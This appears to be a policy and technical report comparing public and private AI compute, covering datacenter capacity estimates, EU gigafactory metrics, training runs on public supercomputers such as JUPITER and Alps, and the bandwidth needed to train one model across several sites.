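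Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger datacenter. Three buildings were running by August 2026, with about 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents. A fourth may open in late December and bring the total to 104,000. The site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which need far more electricity than Nvidia's GB200s for the same work. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,160 for the first part of Colossus 2, which uses GB200s.

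### Campuses with a foreign tenant

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is much larger than any of the public machines. The Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI will use them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI is working with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank on the site, which is part of a campus planned for 5 gigawatts.

The first two buildings of Stargate UAE should hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times as many as JUPITER. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated they would start operating around December 1, 2026, and listed the working capacity as zero on November 18. The estimate is uncertain because the latest satellite image is a year old. Epoch AI expects the site to have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028.

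The size also depends on the US government, which controls exports of advanced chips. Reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's top chips a year. This matches the size of the first stage, since 100,000 GB200s are equivalent to about 253,000 H100s.

Hosting these chips doesn't give the UAE a frontier training program, because OpenAI decides what to train. Abu Dhabi's government uses a separate system, the Sovereign AI Cloud, for its own work. That system has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips of the GB200's generation, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4 percent of the first stage of Stargate UAE. Oracle, an American company, also operates the Sovereign AI Cloud.

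### Why one training run gets less than the headline number

Part of the problem is that EuroHPC JU, Epoch AI and the table above calculate H100-equivalents differently. The table uses 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The choice makes no difference for H100s and GB200s, but Rubins gain more from 8-bit arithmetic, so one Rubin equals about 4 H100s in 16-bit and almost 9 in 8-bit.

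EuroHPC JU combines several formats in one index. For each format p, it calculates a score from the chip's computing speed C and its memory bandwidth BW:

P[p] = 1 / (1 / (I[p] × BW / 0.001) + 1 / C[p])

Here I[p] is a fixed number of operations per byte, which is higher for shorter formats. The formula gives a low score to a chip that is fast at arithmetic but slow at fetching data. EuroHPC JU then adds up the scores using fixed weights and divides the sum by the H100's. The weights total 35 percent for 16-bit formats, 37.5 percent for 8-bit, 22.5 percent for 4-bit and 5 percent for 32-bit.

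On this index, a GB200 counts as 3.44 H100s and a Rubin in a 72-chip rack as 7.26. Much of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, on which the H100 scores zero because it can't do it directly. At Nvidia's published speeds, it makes up about 29 percent of the GB200's score and 42 percent of the Rubin's. Without it, the two chips would count as about 2.4 and 4.2 H100s, close to their 16-bit ratios. Because 4-bit arithmetic is mainly useful for running finished models, the index overstates how much training a site can do.

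Noetra's 27,500 chips equal 111,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 200,000 on the EU index and about 240,000 by Epoch AI's method. A bidder can meet the EU's minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents with 13,800 Rubins, which equal only 56,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains mostly in 8-bit would get considerably more computing power from the same chips.

The EU also allows a large gigafactory to have 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site and the rest of its chips elsewhere, even in another country. In cross-border projects, fast fiber must link the smaller sites to the main one. EuroHPC JU lists backup, workload balancing and specialized processing as the smaller sites' functions, but it does not require that the sites be able to train one model together.

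India is an extreme case of scattered capacity. By late 2025, its national program, the IndiaAI Mission, offered subsidized access to about 38,000 chips. The chips belonged to more than a dozen private providers, so no developer could use them all as one cluster.

Even at a single gigafactory, the public gets only part of the computing time. The EU and member states buy a share, and the consortium sells the rest to companies. The EU's payments can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the EU pays that maximum, member states pay the same amount, and the public gets 34 percent of the computing time, a large gigafactory that opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents on the EU index would provide 13,600 for public use. The initial contracts set aside 40 percent of that for ready-made services such as hosted models, which would leave about 8,200, or 1,100 Rubins. In 90 days,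 these could do 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for DeepSeek-V4.

This calculation is rough because the amount of time depends on bidders' prices, and member states may pay more than the minimum. A public project could also use more chips for a shorter period. For very large training runs, the operator must try to provide the chips as one block, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A government that wants 10,000 chips for three months therefore has no guarantee of getting them. A private customer could negotiate a larger block, but that customer would then decide what to train.

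### How the largest company sites compare

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 818,000. These estimates could be off by a fair amount. Epoch AI often calculates computing capacity from power, and about 80 percent of its power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

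JUPITER has 1.6 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and Horinger has 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7 percent in early November, but the estimate for Colossus 2 has since risen by a third. Noetra would have about 16 percent of Colossus 2's capacity on Epoch AI's 8-bit measure and 7.5 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. If all seven EU gigafactories were built to their minimum size with Rubin chips, together they would have about half of Colossus 2's current capacity in 8-bit arithmetic and less than a quarter in 16-bit.

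By then the company sites will be larger. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. On the same 8-bit measure, a large gigafactory of the minimum full size would have about 3 percent of that, slightly more than Colossus 1 had when it opened in 2024.

Construction speed also differs. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first 110,000 GB200s were running by that October. Those chips alone have more than eleven times JUPITER's computing power. The EU published its gigafactory plan in April 2025 and has not yet chosen who will build the sites.

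However, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor share Colossus 2. A training run that got a tenth of the site would have about 147,000 H100-equivalents, or 58,000 GB200s, which is still six times the size of JUPITER. Noetra could come fairly close to that amount of compute if it gave one run all its chips, which are equivalent to 111,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

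## What has been trained on public supercomputers

The capacities in the previous section assume that one training run uses a whole machine at 35 percent of its peak speed. Real runs have fallen well short of that. The European consortium EUROPA has measured how fast JUPITER can train a model of nearly a trillion parameters, but only on 384 chips. The best-documented completed model from a public machine, Switzerland's Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on at most 4,096 chips at a time.

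### A trillion-parameter model on JUPITER

EUROPA consists of the Italian AI company Domyn and two German Fraunhofer research institutes. In June 2026, it won the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose prize is computing time. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists an earlier Domyn model with 355 billion parameters.

The winner must build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that supports all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes EUROPA's preparations. The mixture-of-experts model has 951.9 billion parameters, of which 32.8 billion are active. Each layer has 384 experts, and the router picks eight for each token.

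JUPITER's designers built it for science in general, so it is awkward for training large models. Each of its GH200 chips joins a graphics processor with 96 GB of fast memory to an ordinary processor (CPU) with 120 GB. The link between the two carries 900 GB/s, while the network to the rest of the machine carries about 25 GB/s per chip, 36 times less. The CPU memory is also small for a GH200, which Nvidia sells with up to 480 GB.

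An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into changes to the parameters. With Adam, a common optimizer, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the US. For EUROPA's model, that comes to about 15 TB, or 40 GB on each of 384 chips.

EUROPA therefore uses sharding, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters. The chips gather a layer's full parameters just before using them and discard them afterward. A gather takes the same time however much text the chips then process, so chips with more free memory can process more text per gather and spend less time waiting per token. EUROPA's first setup processed only 90 tokens per second per chip, less than 2 percent of peak speed, and three main fixes raised that rate.

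The first fix changed where the parameters are stored. EUROPA uses an optimizer called Muon for most of the model. Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once, whereas Adam treats each parameter separately. If every chip has a slice of every matrix, the chips must exchange slices before each Muon update. Muon was slower even on a small model, where Foreman measured 4,556 tokens per second per chip with Muon and 7,245 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, although Muon reached a lower loss. A tool called FlexShard lets developers choose how to divide the parameters among chips, so a matrix can stay whole on the chip that updates it. This suits EUROPA's model well, because nearly all its parameters are in about 85,000 expert matrices of 11 million numbers each, or about 220 matrices per chip. The new placement removed most of the optimizer's network traffic.

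The second fix moved data to the CPU's memory. Developers usually save memory by keeping only some of the forward pass's intermediate results, called activation checkpoints, and recalculating the rest when the backward pass needs them. EUROPA trains on sequences of 65,536 tokens, so each layer's checkpoint takes 0.8 GB, and the checkpoints for all 74 layers take about 60 GB if a single chip holds them. EUROPA sends these checkpoints to the CPU and fetches them back for the backward pass. This could slow training considerably on a machine with an older 64 GB/s link between the CPU and GPU, but the GH200's link can move 0.8 GB in about two milliseconds. The 120 GB of CPU memory limits how much a chip can store this way.

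The third fix changed the scheduling of the parameter gathering. A graphics processor works through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. The software normally prepares each gather on a separate stream, and memory set aside for one stream is not immediately available to another. EUROPA moved the preparation to the stream that does the calculations, so both could use the same memory. This freed about 14 gibibytes (15 GB) per chip, nearly a sixth of the total. However, the preparation no longer overlaps with computing, and developers must request each gather early enough themselves.

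These and some smaller changes raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip. That is 6 × 32.8 billion × 1,300, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴, useful FLOP per second, or 26 percent utilization. Actual utilization was probably higher, because the rule leaves out attention, which could nearly double the arithmetic at this sequence length.

This is a respectable speed. In PyTorch's tests with the cloud company Nebius, DeepSeek-V3 reached 918 tokens per second per chip on 256 of Nvidia's newer B200s, using the same training software. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so that speed is only about 9 percent utilization of the chips. The tests compared two optimizations and weren't meant to reach the highest speed, but they suggest that JUPITER's limitations don't necessarily make it slower than a commercial cluster.

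JUPITER has enough chips for 61 groups of 384. If each group sustained the measured speed for 90 days, together they would process 237 trillion tokens and perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, they would process 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek-V4 trained on, in 13 days, compared with two years for a single group.

However, EUROPA has so far reported a speed on 384 chips, not a completed training run, and that speed may not hold across the whole machine. With batches of 63 million tokens, 61 groups would finish a step in about two seconds. At full network speed, each chip would need another 0.4 seconds per step to combine gradients with the other groups. Some of this communication can overlap with computing, but the same links also carry parameter gathering and traffic between experts.

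EUROPA's prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC JU's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026), not all of JUPITER for 90 days. EuroHPC JU's main machines equal about 37,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, based on approximate chip counts in *BOOM* (Ciccone, 2025), so 2.5 percent is roughly 900 of JUPITER's chips for a year, or all of JUPITER for two weeks. At 1,300 tokens per second per chip, that would be enough to train on 37 trillion tokens, using 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4.

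### Models that public machines have completed

Apertus is a dense model with 70 billion parameters that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed with the national supercomputing center, CSCS. They trained it from scratch on Alps, which has 10,752 GH200s, using 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They released it in September 2025 along with its data and code.

The *Apertus* technical report (2025) estimates that the main run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, which implies a utilization of 32 percent. The chip-hours exclude time lost to failures, downtime and early performance problems. The report estimates that the same run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with a working setup and normal overhead, which implies a utilization of 21 percent. If a run on all of JUPITER lost time in the same proportion, the 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP above would fall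 to about 3.2 × 10²⁵.

| Model | Machine | Chips | Tokens | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | up to 4,096 | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | released September 2025 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps, Switzerland | 2,048 | 2 trillion more | 8 × 10²³ more | released October 2026 |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo, Italy | 1,024 | 10 trillion planned | 5.5 × 10²³ planned | unfinished in July 2026 |
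| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora, US | 3,072 half-chips | 7.8 trillion | 9 × 10²² | completed by August 2026 |

The FLOP figures below the first row are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The largest run in the table used about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models.

Apertus was not a frontier model at release. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, later tested how well several models choose and call software tools. Apertus 70B scored 58.0 percent, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size and nine months older, scored 71.6. Apertus 1.5, which continues the training of the first version and adds images, audio and an optional reasoning mode, scored 70.1. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.1 with only 9 billion parameters.

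Prelude belongs to OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centers that also lists a run with 32 billion parameters. Other European teams have released models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) covers all the EU's official languages and reports results competitive with models of similar size. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages.

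### What sharing a machine adds to the difficulty

Each job on a public supercomputer has a time limit, so a training run that lasts months consists of many jobs in a row. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apertus team had each job save a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state, shortly before its limit so that the next job could continue from there. In the longest stage of Apertus 1.5 70B, time limits and failures split 463 hours of training into 65 jobs averaging about seven hours. Xu and colleagues found that the 70B model's effective training speed was about 30 percent below its uninterrupted speed when they included the time spent starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalled.

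Other projects can also take priority. During the work on Apertus 1.5, another job needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team could train only at night and on weekends. Later, the 70B run had to stop before it had used all its image and audio data because the next Apertus model needed the chips. Sharing a machine can also help a project, as when CSCS temporarily gave the first Apertus project extra chips so that it could meet its release deadline.

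Scheduling rules can conflict with good training practice. Foreman notes that large allocations on US machines favor jobs of about 2,000 nodes (a node is one server with several chips). The easy way to use that many nodes is to add data parallelism, but this makes the batch larger and can push it past the critical batch size. To avoid this, a team has to divide the model itself among more chips, which is harder to program and needs more communication.

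Failures are common on any large cluster, so teams must decide how often to save a checkpoint of the model. The Apertus team used the Young–Daly formula, which sets the best interval between saves at √(2 × S × F), where S is the time a save takes and F is the average time between failures. On Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer, saving a 232 GB checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model stops training for about 24 seconds. If a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 24 × 10,800) = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take up nearly 7 percent of the time. Argonne reduced the pause to 5.4 seconds by saving in the background, which would lower that share to about 3 percent. But an early version of this method sent so much data over the network that it crashed the training job.

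Some failures produce no error message. In May 2026, for example, a job on Aurora stopped making progress after 37 steps. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, shut the job down, replaced one node and restarted the job. Argonne reserves extra nodes for such replacements, for instance a total of 522 for a run that needs 512.

Shared storage also caused problems. Other users' jobs slowed down the file system on Alps and made Apertus' training speed erratic until the team moved its data to faster drives. During the second project, automatic cleanup rules deleted part of the training data, and the team had to generate it again. System updates are also harder on a shared machine. A bug in the operating system kept crashing Apertus jobs. The operating system's developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained the bug.

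Fixing such problems took engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and HPE, the computer's manufacturer, as well as the model's developers. Apertus 1.5 lists a core team of 23 people and many more contributors. At OpenEuroLLM, an engineer in Amsterdam with the title "model babysitter" looks after runs on several supercomputers.

Private clusters have some of the same problems. The American startup Arcee trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, in one month on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026) reports that a software update cut training speed by 10 percent and that Arcee ran into faults as the first user of a new cluster. But Arcee did not have to give up its chips to another project halfway through. Its cluster had about a fifth of JUPITER's computing power, so a public machine could support a similar run if one team had a fixed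 share of it for a month.

### Chips, data, staff and method

More chip time would help. Alps could do 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35 percent utilization, more than four times what Apertus used. But governments have usually divided their machines among many projects. In 2024, four startups that had won an earlier contest shared 8 million chip-hours on the European supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo, according to LUMI. OpenEuroLLM (2025) received more than 10 million hours on four machines, and AI Sweden, one of its partners, expects the project to need more. EUROPA gives one team a prize worth about 8 million H100-hours, which is a better way to get one large model.

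Only part of that time can go into the final run. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, but the logged pretraining runs used only about 2 million. The rest went to work such as experiments, evaluation and later training stages. If EUROPA can use half its prize for the final run, the model will be trained on about 18 trillion tokens with about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024.

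But a lack of chips does not explain why Apertus trailed Llama 3.3 70B. The two models are the same size and both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining them took about the same compute. DeepSeek-V3 used only half as much, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and was one of the strongest open models when it came out nine months before Apertus.

Data is one likely reason. The Apertus team used only openly available text, left out material with restrictive licenses and applied website owners' current opt-outs to older copies of their pages. It also spread its training over far more languages than most developers do. These choices served the project's goals but probably lowered the model's performance somewhat on common benchmarks. Better data can partly make up for a lack of chips. EuroHPC JU reports that models using synthetic text from the MultiSynt project can reach a baseline on multilingual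 tests with 75 percent less compute.

Method matters at least as much. Apertus is dense, although DeepSeek had already shown how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. Its reasoning mode arrived in October 2026, about two years after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the original 70B model's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too low. They give this as one of two reasons why the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 is hardly better than the 8B version at understanding images and audio. The other is that the 70B version's training ended early because of a shortage of chip time.

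Aurora is the clearest example of how little a large machine achieves without a working training method. It has 127,488 half-chips, which software treats as separate processors. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's engineers used 3,072 of these to train a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. By August 2026, Argonne had completed only 2-billion-parameter models. Its 20-billion-parameter run was 13 percent done, and its attempts at 80 billion broke down within the first 14 steps with three optimizers. Foreman traces those failures to 16-bit arithmetic at that model size and recommends a slower start and limits on gradient size.

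Skilled engineers can reduce the number of chips needed by thousands. EUROPA's changes made each chip about 14 times as fast, so its 384 chips now do the work of roughly 5,500 in the original setup.

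## The bandwidth and delay limits on training one model across several sites

Suppose a government has three sites with 10,000 GB200s each, 500 kilometers apart, and wants to train EUROPA's 952-billion-parameter model on all 30,000 chips at once. If all the chips were at one site, a training step would take about half a second. To match that pace, the three sites would need a link between each pair of roughly 20 to 30 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction, or 50 to 75 times the capacity of a 400-gigabit line. With links below about 8 Tb/s, the three sites together would be slower than one of them alone.

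These figures are for synchronous training, in which the sites combine their gradients at every step. Each site processes a third of the batch (data parallelism). Apart from rounding, the updates are the same as on a single large cluster, so splitting the run makes training slower but doesn't make the model worse.

### Step time and synchronization time

The computing time of a step comes from the same rule as the total for a training run:

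step time = 6 × active parameters × batch tokens / cluster speed

EUROPA's model has 32.8 billion active parameters. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used, a training step takes 1.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, 30,000 GB200s do about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, so the step takes 0.47 seconds. The forward pass takes a third of that time (0.16 seconds) and the backward pass takes the rest (0.31 seconds).

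The time the sites need to combine their gradients depends on the link:

synchronization time = bits sent over the link / bandwidth + propagation delay

The gradient is 15.2 terabits, at 16 bits for each of the 951.9 billion parameters. The delay between two of the sites is 2.5 milliseconds. Splitting the run across sites barely slows it if synchronization takes no longer than the computing that can happen at the same time.

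The computation for training on 33 trillion tokens takes 2.9 days on the 30,000 chips, and each extra second of delay per step would add six days to the run.

### What each link has to carry

The 10,000 chips at a site first add up their gradients locally, so that only one sum per site has to travel to the other cities. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) describes this method, called hierarchical all-reduce, as a key building block for training across datacenters.

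The exchange between cities has the same two stages as any ring all-reduce. Each of the three sites first collects and adds up all versions of one third of the gradient, then sends the sum to the other two. In each direction, a link carries a third of the gradient per stage, for a total of two-thirds, or 10.2 terabits.

In a ring of M sites that sends data in both directions, each link carries (M − 1)/M of the gradient each way, which is less than one full gradient no matter how many sites take part. But adding sites adds chips, which shortens each training step, so each link has less time to deliver nearly the same amount of data.

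The network equipment inside each site has more than enough capacity to supply the links between cities. In the GB300 racks that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, each chip has a 400-gigabit connection to other racks, the same as a GB200. Ten thousand chips can therefore send 4,000 Tb/s in total, and the links to two neighboring cities would need only 40 to 65 Tb/s. But a 400-gigabit line between cities would give an entire site only as much bandwidth as one chip has to other racks.

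Each site should keep a full copy of the model, which its chips can divide among themselves. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, calculate that sharding the parameters takes 1.5 times as much traffic as combining gradients once, because the chips must gather the parameters for both the forward and the backward pass. The chips must also repeat the gathering for every portion of the batch. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the gathering on the fastest connections and use slower ones only to combine the gradients of complete copies once per step.

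### Sending the gradient while the chips compute

The chips can keep computing during most of the exchange. They can send a layer's gradient at any time before that layer's next update, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers. The software usually collects the gradients of a few layers in a "bucket" and sends each bucket as soon as it is full.

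If the whole exchange has to fit into the backward pass, each link must carry 10.2 terabits in 0.31 seconds, which requires 32 Tb/s. The exchange can also continue into the next forward pass, which reaches the final layers last, so their data can be sent after the data for earlier layers. That allows 0.47 seconds in total and lowers the requirement to 21.5 Tb/s. Using the forward pass is harder in practice because many developers limit the overall size of the gradient to keep training stable, and the software can't calculate that size until it has the entire gradient.

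The table compares the three sites with a single site training the same model with the same batch size at 1.42 seconds per step. A value of 3 would mean that splitting the run loses no throughput.

| Link between each pair of sites, each way | Synchronization time | Speed relative to one site, no overlap | Speed relative to one site, overlap with backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 Tb/s | 25 s | 0.055 | 0.055 |
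| 4 Tb/s | 2.5 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 Tb/s | 1.0 s | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 Tb/s | 0.51 s | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 32 Tb/s | 0.32 s | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 Tb/s | 0.11 s | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 400 Tb/s | 0.03 s | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Splitting the run of 33 trillion tokens across sites connected by a 400 Gb/s line would take about five months, while one site alone would finish in nine days. Using several sites becomes faster than using one only above about 8 Tb/s if communication overlaps well with computation, or about 11 Tb/s if there is no overlap. A government with less bandwidth than that should train on one site and use the others for something else, unless it synchronizes the sites less often than every step.

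But a single pair of modern fibers could carry 32 Tb/s. Epoch AI assumes that one pair can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 Tb/s, and the example would need only 40 of those channels on each route.

The calculated bandwidth requirement assumes that each chip processes its share of the batch, about 2,100 tokens, in one go. If the chips process it in four portions, the gradient isn't complete until the backward pass of the last portion. That leaves less than 0.08 seconds for the exchange, so each link would need almost 130 Tb/s. A developer who plans to split a run across sites should therefore use as few portions as memory allows.

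Faster computing also increases the bandwidth that the links between sites need. Fan and colleagues trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, and each chip was only 2 percent slower than in a run on 4,096. This is good evidence that a site of about 10,000 chips can efficiently train a model larger than EUROPA's. If the three sites reached the same speed per chip, a step would take 0.39 seconds and the links would need 26 to 39 Tb/s.

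### Why larger batches are a poor substitute for bandwidth

The gradient is the same size however much text goes into it, so doubling the batch doubles the computing time but not the amount of data to send. To complete the exchange over a 400-gigabit line while they compute, the three sites would need batches of about 3.4 billion tokens, 54 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

The critical batch size makes this impractical. A batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, additional text adds little, but the chips still have to process it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of small models to measure this effect and found that a simple formula fits it well:

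tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, the model needs twice the minimum number of tokens to reach a given loss. Above that size, the number of tokens needed rises almost in proportion to the batch size, so larger batches hardly reduce the number of steps.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the effect of batch size depends on the amount of training data and very little on model size. A government therefore can't count on a larger model to tolerate larger batches, though training on more tokens helps.

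Epoch AI extrapolates from these results to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run of 2,000 trillion tokens. The same trend gives about 165 million for a run of 33 trillion. The formula then implies that batches of 3.4 billion tokens would take 16 times as many tokens, and 16 times as much computing, as batches of 63 million. Even with three times as many chips, the three sites would need about 45 days, five times as long as one site alone.

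A moderate increase in batch size, to 126 million tokens, would halve the bandwidth required but take 28 percent more computing. That could be worthwhile for a project that can't get enough fiber. If the fiber is available, using it is probably better, because the extra computing would occupy more than a fifth of 30,000 chips to save 20 channels on a cable.

The estimate of 165 million is rough because it extrapolates from much smaller runs. One of the largest in *Power Lines* trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, and 33 trillion is 330 times as many. The critical batch size also rises during a run, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found, so developers usually start with smaller batches. These batches make steps shorter, so a link that is just fast enough for the full batch size will slow the beginning of the run. Most of the training happens at the full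 size, so the total slowdown should be small.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to split

Combining the two formulas shows what the bandwidth requirement depends on. If the exchange can use the whole step and the delay is negligible, each link needs, in bits per second in each direction:

bandwidth = (16/6) × (M − 1)/M × (total parameters / active parameters) × (cluster speed / batch tokens)

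The model's size affects the required bandwidth only through the ratio of total to active parameters. Doubling both doubles the size of the gradient but also the time each step takes, so the required bandwidth stays the same. If only the total doubles, the sites must send twice as much data in the same time.

EUROPA's model has 29 times as many total parameters as active ones. A dense model of the same size would take almost 14 seconds per step, so a link of 0.74 Tb/s between each pair of sites would be enough. Two ordinary 400-gigabit lines would provide that.

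This doesn't make the dense model a better choice. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would take all 30,000 chips 83 days instead of three. The sites would exchange the same amount of data over the whole run, but they would have 29 times as long to do it. For a government with poor links between its sites, a dense model would keep the chips busy nearly all the time, but mostly with arithmetic that a better design avoids.

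The experts cause the problem because an average expert in EUROPA's model sees only 1 in 48 tokens, but its gradient contains as much data as if it had seen all of them. Fan and colleagues derive a similar result for moving expert parameters between chips. The number of tokens per expert determines whether the transfer can finish while the chips are computing. The expert's size doesn't matter, because transfer time and computing time both grow in proportion to it.

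*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) estimates that, in a cluster of H100s training a dense model, each chip needs about 2,500 tokens per step to keep computing while the gradients travel. For a model with 128 experts, of which four are active, the estimate rises by a factor of 32, to about 80,000 tokens per chip. Developers avoid this within a site by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip exchanges gradients for only a few of them. This doesn't help between sites, because each site still has to send the gradients of every expert.

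Models are also becoming sparser. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, and DeepSeek-V4 has 33 times as many. On the same chips with the same batch size, V4 needs 1.8 times as much bandwidth as V3.

Pipeline parallelism between sites avoids this problem. Each site would hold a third of the layers and pass intermediate results to the next site, while the gradients of all the experts would stay within their own sites. The size of EUROPA's activation checkpoints implies about 12 kilobytes of intermediate results per token. A batch of 63 million tokens would then send about 6 terabits across each boundary in each direction, compared with 10 terabits for data parallelism. Spreading this traffic over a whole step would take 13 Tb/s.

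Although a pipeline can reduce traffic between sites, How To Scale Your Model points out that the sites are idle at the beginning and end of each step, while the first results travel down the line and the last corrections travel back. The layers also have to be divided so that all sites take equally long. Pipeline traffic grows with the batch, so for batches above about 100 million tokens, data parallelism would send less. A pipeline is worth considering for three sites and a very sparse model, but it would be a mistake for a dense model.

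### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

The most detailed public plan for a synchronous training run over long distances is much larger than anything a government has proposed. In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how to spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect the sites.

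Ten gigawatts could power about 51,000 GB200 racks with 3.7 million chips in total. At 30 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. For a run of this size, Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can last at most 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants synchronization to add no more than 5 percent to the run time even if none of it overlaps with computing, which leaves about 250 milliseconds per step.

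The gradient is 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites would transmit it in about 190 milliseconds. One trip around the ring takes another 24 milliseconds, and the switches at each site add 28 microseconds each. The total is a little under 220 milliseconds, so the design meets the target.

A link carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and would need about 120 pairs of fibers. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the datacenters. Each site could also send data fast enough to fill its links. The smallest would have about 1,530 racks with a combined network capacity of 44 petabits per second, and its two links would use 12 petabits per second.

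This result depends mostly on the batch size. If the critical batch size were low enough to force the run to use batches of 63 million tokens, a step would take only 0.28 seconds, and 5 percent of that is 14 milliseconds. The signal needs 24 milliseconds to get around the ring, so adding fiber could not meet the target. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the smallest batch that could meet it is about 110 million tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion comes from extending a trend to 20,000 times as many tokens as in the run mentioned above, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but a tenfold error seems less likely.

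Assuming that the exchange cannot overlap with computation makes the plan look harder than it is. If the exchange could run during the backward pass, each link would need only about 340 terabits per second, or 230 if it could run throughout the step. The planned links have at least 17 times the capacity needed in either case. This margin would largely make up for a mistake about the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, the 6-petabit-per-second links would still finish most of the exchange during the backward pass, and the rest would lengthen each step by roughly a tenth.

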